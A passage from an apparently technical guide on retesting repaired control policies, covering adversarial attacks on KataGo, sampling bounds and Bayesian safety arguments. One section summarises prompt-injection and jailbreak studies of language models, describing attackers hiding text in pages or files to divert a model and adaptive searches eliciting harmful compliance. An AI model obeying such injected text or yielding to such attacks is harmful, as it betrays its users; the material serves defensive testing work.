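The aircraft study used a tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied deep reinforcement learning to a driving simulation, and found more likely failures than tree search did, and found them more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues report two weaknesses of adaptive stress testing. It tends to find failures that the car could not have avoided, and it keeps finding the same types. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a larger and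 more varied set of failures.

### Replaying, continuing and starting afresh

Testers who have an adversary from before the repair can replay it unchanged, continue its training against the repaired policy, or train a new one from random weights.

| Retest | If the adversary succeeds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the old adversary | The repair missed a known weakness | The policy resists this adversary's strategy, but perhaps no other |
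| Continue its training | A variant of the known weakness probably remains | The weakness may be gone, or the training may be stuck on a strategy that no longer works |
| Train a fresh adversary | The policy has a weakness, possibly of another kind | This search found nothing within its budget |

An adversary reacts to the policy, so rerunning an old adversary against the repaired policy covers more situations than replaying recorded scenarios. However, the adversary learned its strategy from the old policy's mistakes. Training it further against the repaired policy usually takes less computation than training a new adversary from scratch, because it can already steer the policy into difficult situations. Testers should also run any successful adversary against the old policy to see whether the weakness is probably a remaining failure or a new one.

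### The original attack on KataGo

The evidence from Go programs on how these retests differ is unusually detailed. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading open-source program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. How well it plays depends largely on how much it searches before each move, which is measured in visits.

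In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. They trained each adversary only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

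Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's own training used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues repaired this by barring KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The old adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

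The repair looked complete after the replay, but the researchers then trained another adversary from random weights against the repaired version. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, often only one move after KataGo's estimate of its chances drops sharply. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

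This weakness existed before the repair, since the adversary also won 97.3% of games against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits. The first adversary did not find it because the passing trick was easier to find. The ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor) to find, compared with 20 for the passing trick.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. The ring adversary won none of 50 games against a version trained this way, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against such versions. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

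### Three defences against new adversaries

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions, which had run for a year by December 2023. For the second, they alternated between repair and attack for nine rounds. In each repair, they trained KataGo on 18% games against the latest adversary and 82% games against itself, using the self-play to preserve its ordinary play. The third was a program trained from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

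The table shows how often each adversary won. The last column compares the adversary's training, including any earlier training it started from, with that of the program it attacked. Dashes mark figures that are missing from the study or do not apply.

| Program | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 KataGo | Ring, continued training | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
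| December 2023 KataGo | Gift, from an early checkpoint | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| May 2024 KataGo | The same ring adversary, replayed | – | 3% | – | – |
| May 2024 KataGo | The same gift adversary, replayed | 0% | – | – | – |
| May 2024 KataGo | Ring, continued training | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained through all nine rounds | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from an early checkpoint | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
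| After nine rounds | Ring, from the original adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring adversary, replayed | 2.5% | – | – | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring, continued training | – | – | 78% | 467% |

All three defences held up well against old adversaries. The version from the nine rounds, for example, lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had trained against. But none withstood adversaries with new training. The May 2024 KataGo shows the contrast most clearly. Its developers had added positions from both adversaries that beat the December version, and those two almost stopped winning, but an adversary with new training won three games in four.

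Training the adversaries over the nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as the repairs. The rounds also left the final version weaker at ordinary Go, and the unrepaired KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used the same number of visits.

"From an early checkpoint" means that training started from a snapshot of the original adversary rather than from scratch. The snapshot was taken before the adversary had learned to capture rings, yet one of the new adversaries learned a ring attack by itself. The other found the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

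Every other new attack was a variation on the ring. The rings differed in size, shape and the stones inside them. A person who knows how to beat one could almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo did not generalise this way. In a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare in its self-play games, while the number of possible ring situations is enormous. He expects any one adversary to find one or two flaws, somewhat arbitrarily, and exploit them without discovering the many others.

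Most of these weaknesses probably predated the repairs. The adversary trained against the May 2024 version also beat earlier ones, and KataGo's developer found that older networks misevaluated the gift positions too. The Go experiments are therefore strong evidence that replay can miss remaining failures, but much weaker evidence about how often repairs cause new ones.

### Later evidence and the limits of the Go results

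Some new designs are still tested only by replaying the original adversary. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined a conventional network with transformer layers. In 720 games starting from ring positions, the original adversary beat the conventional network 70% of the time and the combined network 24% of the time. The researchers did not train a new adversary against the combined network. Such an adversary could probably win more than 24% of games, because the vision transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary but was then beaten by a newly trained one.

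KataGo's project page announced stronger networks in March and April 2026 but reports no tests of them against newly trained adversaries, so it is unclear whether the new networks share the weakness.

A similar pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network reduced the adversary's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. Successful attacks on the network's weakest point fell by 96%, but most of the remaining successful attacks were on a point the adversary had not exploited before.

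Go gives an adversary far more freedom than most control tasks do. The opponent chooses every second move and can use a hundred moves to steer the game into a position that ordinary players never reach. Wind does not respond to an aircraft's mistakes, and the car ahead has a limit on how hard it can brake. An adversary with too much freedom will find failures that could never happen on a road, so testers should limit its actions to what is physically possible and record how likely each failing sequence is. Within those limits, a policy may resist every adversary even if it would fail against an unrestricted one.

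As with the aircraft searches, each adversary trained to reach rare positions, so its win rate does not measure how often the policy would fail in use. Results also depend on the program's settings. Two adversaries that beat the nine-round version at 512 visits hardly ever won at 4,096, so testers should run the policy with the settings it will have in use.

### Renewed testing of language models

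Developers of language models face opponents who can choose almost any text, so their problem is more like Go than braking. One risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or file to divert a model from its user's task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that many academic tests of defences used attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

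Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning while the models it attacked trained to resist it. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The result of the retest depended on the type of test:

- GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded attack from a 2025 competition between human attackers, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success.
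- When the attacking model searched for new attacks in the same settings, under 4% of attempts succeeded.
- On other attacks and tasks held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, although grading errors and ambiguous tasks account for some of the shortfall.

The figure of under 4% comes from the same attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on, so an attacker trained differently might do better. Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained against a single model tended to repeat one type of attack, while training against several models produced more varied attacks.

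*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models would comply with 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A search that adapted to the models' replies succeeded for 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. It succeeded for 8.8% against the newer Fable 5.1, but Franco had also switched to a newer attacking model, so part of the increase from Fable 5 may come from the attacker. Testers who upgrade a searcher between two versions of a policy should run the new searcher on both.

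### Choosing and checking the searchers

A reasonably varied set of searches consists of Bayesian optimisation over the starting state, random search, continued training of the old adversary, and training of at least two new adversaries with different seeds. The set could also include a method that doesn't train an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which searches directly for situations that expose a policy's weaknesses.

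Each method should get the same budget, and the repaired policy should get as much searching as the old one. In the nine-round experiment, the versions from rounds five, six and eight looked hard to beat, but the adversaries in rounds six and eight had trained for only about 300 GPU-days each. The final adversary, which trained for 1,005 GPU-days in its own round, beat every version. The budget should include any training that an adversary inherits. The adversary that beat the May 2024 KataGo needed only 293 additional GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's training, but the figure rises to 9% when the adversary's earlier training is included.

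Before the real search, testers can use planted failures of different kinds to compare the searchers. Besides the copy of the braking controller that brakes too weakly in a small patch, they might make one that releases the brakes at a combination of gap and closing speed that occurs only if the car ahead speeds up and then brakes hard. Ten searches of each copy might give these invented results:

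| Searcher | Patch of starting states | Failure that needs a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Continued adversary | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Fresh adversary | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

In that case, finding no failures with Bayesian optimisation would not be evidence against failures that need a sequence of steps. Running a fresh adversary against the old policy is another useful check, because that policy's failures are real. If the adversary cannot find them within the planned budget, it is too weak to test the repair. Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones, so testers should vary their size and the number of steps they require.

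Tseng and colleagues' work includes a natural example of this check. Their nine-round policy would have looked nearly unbeatable at 4,096 visits if they had not tested it against the adversary trained through all nine rounds.

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, an attack adapted to a defence should almost always do much better than one that ignores it. If an adversary trained against the repaired policy does no better than the old one, testers should therefore suspect a problem with its training before concluding that the repair worked.

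To combine the results, testers should count a starting state as failing if any searcher caused a failure from it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends the same for image classifiers. If three searchers each cause failures from 5 of 100 starting states, with no overlap, their average success rate is 5%, but the policy can fail from 15% of the states.

For every search, including those that found nothing, testers should record the method, starting weights, seed, budget, lowest robustness and progress over time. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly, so a flat curve does not prove that more training would be useless. Testers should also watch some of the runs. At one point, 59% of the gift adversary's training games were reaching the move limit because it had learned to drag them out. It stopped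 doing this only after Tseng and colleagues counted such games as losses and then increased the penalty.

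## Calculating what a random sample without failures shows

A guided search that finds no failures does not show how common they are, but random sampling can put an upper limit on their rate. Testers draw scenarios independently from a stated distribution, run the policy on each and count the failures.

### How many passing runs are enough

Let p be the failure probability. Each random scenario passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n independent scenarios all pass is

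(1 − p)ⁿ.

In the braking example, the new failing patch covers 0.1% of the square. If every point is equally likely to be drawn, the probability that 200 draws all miss the patch is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%.

Testers don't know p, so they ask how large it could be before a clean sample would be surprising. At the usual 95% confidence level, that means a chance of 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper bound

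p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all 200 random draws pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.49%. If the policy failed more often than that, fewer than 5% of samples of 200 would contain no failures.

For small p, the bound is roughly 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 draws, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

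The same equation gives the number of draws that testers need, all of which must pass.

| To show a failure probability below | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99% confidence | Chance that 200 draws find a failure at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 2% |

If some draws fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives from the same kind of test. The bound is the value of p at which a sample would have a 5% chance of containing that many failures or fewer. One failure in 200 draws gives a bound of 2.35%. The five failures in the earlier comparison on 1,000 held-out scenarios give 1.05%, about twice the observed rate of 0.5%.

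### What the bound means

The bound applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. Even if a tenth of real traffic fell inside the new patch, 200 uniform random draws from the square would still have an 82% chance of all passing, which would give a bound of 1.49%.

95% confidence also doesn't mean a 95% probability that the policy is safe. For example, a poor repair process might produce 1,000 policies, of which 990 fail in 2% of scenarios and ten never fail. A policy with a 2% failure rate has a 1.8% chance of passing 200 draws, so about 17 of the 990 would pass, along with the ten that never fail. All 27 would get an upper bound of 1.49% on their failure rate, but 17 of them fail in 2% of scenarios.

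No number of random draws proves that failures do not exist. Even 2,995 draws have a 74% chance of missing a failure region that covers 0.01% of the square. A low failure probability per encounter can also make a failure likely over many encounters. Littlewood and Wright (1997) point out in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that a bound on the failure probability does not directly give the chance that a system will get through its working life without failing. A policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each encounter has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 encounters.

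The draws must also be independent, so testers should count whole runs instead of individual actions. A 10-second braking run contains 100 commands, so 200 runs contain 20,000. Putting 20,000 into the formula would give a bound of 0.015% per command, but two commands a tenth of a second apart are almost the same test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) makes a similar point about a monitor that repeatedly decides whether a car should intervene. Its successive decisions can depend on each other, so independence is at best an approximation.

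### Why guided runs do not count

The formula assumes that every draw has the same chance p of hitting a failure, regardless of earlier results. Bayesian optimisation breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose each scenario. The formula gives an 82% chance of missing the patch in 200 draws, but a search with a poorly fitting model, like the one in the earlier worked example, might miss it almost every time, and one with a better model might nearly always find it. An adversary also breaks the assumption because it learns to choose disturbances that ordinary traffic may rarely produce.

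Testers who have 200 clean guided runs and 100 clean random ones can therefore use only the random runs, which give a bound of 2.95%. Bounds for guided searches need extra assumptions about how smoothly robustness varies.

Testers should draw a separate random sample after the guided search, once the developers have frozen the policy. The search comes first because it usually finds failures in fewer runs, and any repair made after the random sample would make that sample out of date. Before drawing the sample, testers should fix the distribution, the sample size and the number of failures they would accept. They should also report any earlier samples that failed, because repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck.

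### Estimating rarer failures with importance sampling

Showing that a policy fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million passing draws. Importance sampling can estimate small failure probabilities with far fewer runs. Testers draw dangerous scenarios more often than they normally occur, then give each one a smaller weight to compensate. If a scenario has density d in the stated distribution and the testers draw it with density q, its weight is d/q. The estimate is

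(1/N) × the sum of the weights of all failed runs,

where N is the number of runs. This is most useful when some failures are unavoidable or depend on random noise, so that the rate matters and not just whether a failure exists.

In the braking example, testers might put a box around the scenarios where the guided search found the lowest robustness. Say the box covers 1% of the square and happens to contain the whole failing patch. They take half their draws from the box and half from the entire square. Points in the box are then 0.5/0.01 + 0.5 = 50.5 times as likely as under even sampling, so each has a weight of about 0.02. Points outside are half as likely, so each has a weight of 2.

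About 5% of the draws now hit the patch. A sample of 1,000 contains about 50 failures, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0198/1,000, or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. The estimate's typical error is about 14% of that value. An even sample of 1,000 would contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time.

The ideal sampling distribution would draw only failing scenarios, in proportion to how often they normally occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that the estimate would then have no sampling error. Testers would have to know every failure already, so practical methods approximate this distribution. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) approximates it with a statistical model fitted to earlier runs. This shows how a guided search can contribute to a valid estimate once its runs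 are properly weighted. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains a predictor of which starting conditions lead to failure, and can reuse data from the agent's own training. In two tasks, the predictor helped reduce the number of runs needed to find failures by factors of 198 and 3,100. After a repair, old data could mislead this predictor, as they can mislead Bayesian optimisation.

### When importance sampling gives false confidence

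Suppose the repaired braking controller has another failing patch of the same size outside the box. The 1,000 draws miss it 61% of the time. When they do, the estimate stays near 0.1%, although the true failure probability is 0.2%, and the error calculated from the 50 failures inside the box is still only 14%. If the testers had drawn from the box alone, they would have missed the other patch every time. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the sampling distribution must cover every failing scenario, which drawing from the box alone does not do.

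Meeting that condition is not enough. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove that an estimate can be far too low and still look accurate, using a case with failures at both ends of a bell curve. For example, suppose a policy fails if a gust of wind, measured in standard deviations, is above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability is about 0.14%. Testers who know only about the failures above 4 might draw gusts from a bell curve centred on 4. About half their runs fail, and the estimate settles near 0.0032%, which is 44 times too low. A single gust below −3 would have a weight of at least 485 million and would expose the error, but the chance of drawing one is about 1 in 800 billion.

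Missing a failure region is sometimes less serious than this. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example where the estimate is about 46% too low, which is arguably tolerable because it still has the right order of magnitude. Testers cannot easily tell from the sample which case they are in, but they can reduce the risk by always taking some draws from the full distribution and by placing boxes around the weak points that several different searches found.

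### Adding prior knowledge

All the bounds so far use only runs of the new policy. Bayesian inference can also use what testers knew beforehand, which they express as a prior distribution over the failure probability and then update with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for convenience can make it unjustifiably optimistic.

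Conservative Bayesian inference asks testers for only a few beliefs that they can defend. It then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Suppose testers want to show that a failure probability is at most 0.1%, and before sampling they have confidence θ that it is at most 0.01%. After n passing runs, the worst-case confidence is

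θ × 0.9999ⁿ / [θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, it reaches 95% after 830 runs, compared with 2,995 under the standard formula. With θ = 0.1, it needs 5,710 runs. Prior knowledge reduces the number of runs needed only when it is strong, and the evidence for it must come from outside the sample.

### When evidence from the old version counts

Zhao and colleagues also ask how much an old version of a car's record can count as evidence that a new version is safe. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. Given 90% prior confidence that it is 100 times safer than human drivers, those miles are just enough to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many fatality-free miles the new version needs to support the same claim.

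| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The old miles count in full only if the testers are certain that the new version is no worse. If they are 80% confident, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, partly because the calculation replaces the strong prior belief about the old version with a weaker one about the new. The standard formula, which uses no prior knowledge, would require 275 million miles.

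*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem for safety software such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. In one case, assessors are 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After the new system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its worst-case expected failure probability is 0.104%. More tests can never bring it below 0.1%, because the assessors' beliefs allow the old system to fail exactly that often and the new one to be no better. One remedy is to argue that the old system may have had no faults. Developers of a repaired policy can't use that argument, since they already have a counterexample.

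Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to use beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one, even when the new version is certain to be no worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old policy is equally likely to fail in 0.01% or 1% of scenarios. If testers give the new policy the same prior, 300 passing runs lower its expected failure probability to 0.058%. But suppose the repair would reduce a 1% failure rate only to 0.3% and leave a 0.01% rate unchanged. The new policy is then never worse than the old one, yet after the same 300 passes its expected failure probability is 0.096%. The passes rule out less in this case because a policy that fails 0.3% of the time can easily pass 300 runs, whereas one that fails 1% of the time probably would not.

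A long clean record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. Being 90% sure that the new version is no worse doesn't specify when the other 10% applies. In the worst case, it applies when the old version was excellent, and the new one is then inadequate. A longer clean record makes this case more likely because it is evidence that the old version was excellent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this paradox with a stronger condition, which requires the probability that the new version is no worse to be the same whatever the old version's true failure rate.

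Even then, the old policy's record can reduce the testing needed only so far. For the 0.1% target, with 80% prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, the new policy needs 1,731 passing runs if the old policy's record is not counted. It still needs 830 with an unlimited failure-free record for the old policy and 90% confidence in the stronger condition. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use the same figures with the weaker condition and find that 1,000 failure-free old scenarios replace only about 120 new ones. They studied an unchanged car in a new season and left software changes to later work.

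### Whether a repaired policy qualifies

How strongly one can claim that a repaired system is "no worse" than the old one depends on the type of repair. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, give the example of adding an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe action. Barring design errors, the new system should then fail only where the old one did. For a bug fix, they limit confidence in the claim according to how often similar fixes have made systems less reliable. Retraining a network is a weak basis for the claim, as the first repair of the Super Mario agent on level 4 showed.

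"No worse" also refers to the total failure probability, so a repair can meet this standard and still cause new failures, as in the braking example.

If the old version failed during its own random sample, that counts against the new one. Littlewood and Wright considered reactor software whose failure probability had to be below 0.1%, with 99% confidence. If all failure probabilities are assumed equally likely before testing, the software must handle 4,602 demands in a row without a failure. If it fails and developers fix the fault, the new version needs 6,634 after a failure on the first demand, 5,635 after one on demand 1,000, and 2,033 after one on demand 4,602, because the failure-free demands before the failure still count.

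That reduction is hard to justify for a retrained policy, because the calculation does not account for the possibility that the fix introduces a serious new fault. Testers can keep the longer requirement after an early failure and insist on the full 4,602 after a late one.

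## Establishing what a guided search without failures shows

The binomial formula does not apply to guided runs. A guided search that found no failures is evidence about untested scenarios only if testers assume something about how robustness varies between scenarios. Without such an assumption, they cannot rule out that the policy passes every tested scenario by 3 metres but fails halfway between any two of them.

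### Clearing the scenarios around each run

The simplest assumption is a limit L on how fast robustness can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. For any two scenarios a and b,

|robustness of a − robustness of b| ≤ L × distance between a and b.

A run with robustness r then rules out failures within a distance of r/L, because robustness can fall by at most r over that distance. Suppose L is 20 metres in the braking square, so that a shift of 0.01 changes the smallest gap by at most 0.2 metres. A run with a robustness of 3 metres rules out failures in a disc of radius 0.15, and a run with a robustness of 0.2 metres does so in a disc of radius 0.01. If the discs together cover the whole square, it contains no failures. This argument works for any set of runs, including those chosen by a guided search.

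*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule to decide which settings of a real machine are safe to try next. It also allows for measurement errors of up to E, which shrinks the radius to (r − E)/L.

Testers can cover the square by dividing it into cells and running the scenario at the centre of each. In a 32 by 32 grid, the corners of a cell are 0.022 from its centre, so with L = 20 each run needs a robustness of at least 0.44 metres to clear its cell. If a run passes by less, testers can split that cell into four and run the new centres, which need only 0.22 metres each. Cells where the policy barely passes need many splits. A scenario with a robustness of exactly zero passes but clears nothing around it, so this method may never clear a policy that only just meets the requirement.

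If testers set L too low, they will clear scenarios that fail. In the earlier search over the gap alone, runs at gaps of 0, 0.2 and 0.6 had robustness values of 0.9, 0.4 and 1.2 metres, and the policy failed at gaps of 0.10 to 0.13. The steepest change between neighbouring runs was 2.5 metres per unit of gap, but the true value of L is at least 9, because robustness falls from 0.9 to zero between gaps of 0 and 0.10.

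| Run | Gaps cleared if L = 2.5 | Gaps cleared if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap 0, robustness 0.9 | 0 to 0.36 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Gap 0.2, robustness 0.4 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Gap 0.6, robustness 1.2 | 0.12 to 1 | 0.47 to 0.73 |

When the limit is estimated from the runs, three runs are enough to classify every gap as safe, even the gaps that contain failures. Any error in such an estimate makes it too low, because the steepest change may lie between the tested scenarios.

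There is no limit on how fast robustness changes between scenarios if it jumps, as it can at a collision. Suppose a car must stay in its lane while it passes a parked van. In one scenario it misses the van by a millimetre and stays in its lane with a metre to spare. In a neighbouring scenario it clips the van and spins two metres over the line. Robustness differs by 3 metres however close the two scenarios are, so the first run shows only that its own scenario is safe. A policy that chooses between separate actions, such as braking and steering, can cause similar jumps where it switches from one to the other.

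Even without a jump, L can be very large, because small differences can grow during a run. If every step increases a difference by 5%, 100 steps multiply it by about 130.

### The cost of covering the search space

Testers who don't know L can still rule out failing regions of a given size and shape. In the braking example, the new failing patch is a square about 0.0316 on each side. The cell centres of a 32 by 32 grid are 0.03125 apart, slightly less than the patch's width, so a test at every one of the 1,024 centres must hit it, wherever it lies. The same number of random draws would have a 36% chance of missing it.

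This guarantee depends on the shape and orientation of the patch. The same patch turned by 45 degrees could fit between the centres, and so could a strip of the same area, 0.01 wide and 0.1 long.

With six scenario parameters, the same spacing takes 32⁶ runs, or about 1.07 billion, which would last 34 years at one run per second. That grid is fine enough to find a far smaller target, a six-dimensional cube with sides of 0.0316 that fills only a billionth of the space. A cube that fills 0.1% of the space has sides of 0.316, and a grid with four values per parameter is certain to hit it with only 4,096 runs. But a failure may depend on narrow ranges of only two parameters, such as gap and speed, and occur at any value of the other four. Such a region can also fill 0.1% of the space, and the coarse grid could miss it.

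Choosing scenarios more cleverly does not avoid the problem. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) proves a limit on every search method by counting the places where a low point could be. We can apply the same argument to the braking square by dividing it into 400 cells, each 0.05 wide. A search with 200 runs leaves at least 200 cells untested, and the failing patch could fit in any of them. If robustness is the same everywhere outside the patch, results from the other cells cannot indicate where it is.

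### Certifying a policy with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process replaces the fixed limit L with a more detailed assumption about smoothness. Ghosh and colleagues also give a condition for certifying a policy with this model. They use the pessimistic values from their search, each a prediction minus b standard deviations, as lower confidence limits. If the combined limit for the whole requirement is positive in every scenario, the policy is safe throughout the search space with probability at least 1 − δ. Their search always runs the scenario with the lowest combined limit, so testers need to check only that scenario's limit.

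The multiplier b is

B₁ + … + B_q + 4s√(1 + ln(1/δ) + I).

Here q is the number of margins and s describes the size of the measurement noise. Large errors must be no more common than in a normal distribution. The quantity I measures how much the runs so far have reduced the model's uncertainty. Each B is an upper bound on the norm of one margin, and the norm measures the margin's size and roughness relative to the chosen kernel. With three margins, B = 2 for each, s = 0.05, δ = 5% and I = 10, b is about 6.7, of which the three norm bounds contribute 6.

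The 5% accounts only for unlucky noise. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which supplies a key step of the proof, notes that the limits hold even if an adversary chooses the function, provided its norm stays within the bound. A deterministic simulator has no noise, so b is the sum of the norm bounds. If any of these bounds is wrong, the stated probability no longer applies.

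For the kernel used in the earlier examples, a dip with the same shape and width as the kernel and a depth of 1 metre has a norm of 1. A narrower dip of the same depth has a larger norm. If the dip is narrower than about 0.71 times the length scale, its norm is infinite, so no bound is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues warn that a length scale unsuited to the function can invalidate the assumption in this way.

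The three runs from the gap example can produce a false certificate. The smoothest function that fits them has a norm of 0.75, measured from the initial expectation of 1 metre. If testers use that as the bound, the lower limit is positive at every gap from 0 to 1, so they certify a policy that fails at gaps of 0.10 to 0.13. A function that fits the three runs and reaches zero in the middle of that range has a norm of at least 3.5. Bull proves that a norm calculated from the runs in this way never exceeds the true one, but it can be too low when the function has a spike that no run has reached.

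### Whether anyone can know the norm

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a usable upper bound. Published software for choosing safe settings had replaced b with a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4. The researchers tested the effect of this substitution on invented functions with a known norm of 10.

The first experiment used 100 functions, with 10,000 noisy data sets drawn from each. With b = 2, the true function left the model's confidence band in 27% of cases on average, though the share varied greatly between functions. A search that was supposed to try only safe settings was then run 10,000 times on one function.

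| Multiplier b | Searches that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with the true norm of 10 | 0 |
| Calculated with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The calculated multipliers were supposed to keep the chance of an error below 1%, but 13% of searches went wrong when the norm was set to a quarter of its true value. Although these searches tuned settings and did not test a repaired policy, they relied on the same kind of confidence limit as the certificate.

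A very large bound is safer but may make the method useless, because the lower limit then stays negative almost everywhere. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) also concludes that typical engineering knowledge cannot yet supply a bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from the data, deliberately erring on the high side, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting search. It also considers a Lipschitz constant similarly hard to estimate. Bull's argument about unseen spikes implies that any guarantee based on an estimated norm must still assume that functions with such spikes are absent or unlikely.

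Ghosh and colleagues counted counterexamples in their experiments but reported no certificates. In the two-wave test described earlier, the lowest point of the true curve lay outside the single model's 95% band, so limits calculated from that model were unreliable. In another experiment, a car approached an obstacle, and there were 100 parameters, one for each sensor reading. In 250 runs, the guided search found more collisions than random sampling did, but a certificate would also need a reliable bound on the norm of a function of 100 variables.

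Testers can check the model against the random sample they draw after the search. If its 95% intervals contain the results of only 150 of 200 random runs, the model is wrong and so is any certificate based on it. A good result is weaker evidence that the model is right, because all 200 runs could miss a patch that covers 0.1% of the square.

### How many runs a guarantee needs

Regret bounds limit how far a search can remain from the lowest robustness. The regret of a run is its robustness minus the lowest robustness anywhere in the search space. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved such a bound for searches that use confidence limits, and Ghosh and colleagues adapted it to requirements with several margins. With high probability, the average regret after n runs is at most

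√(C × b² × γ / n), where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²).

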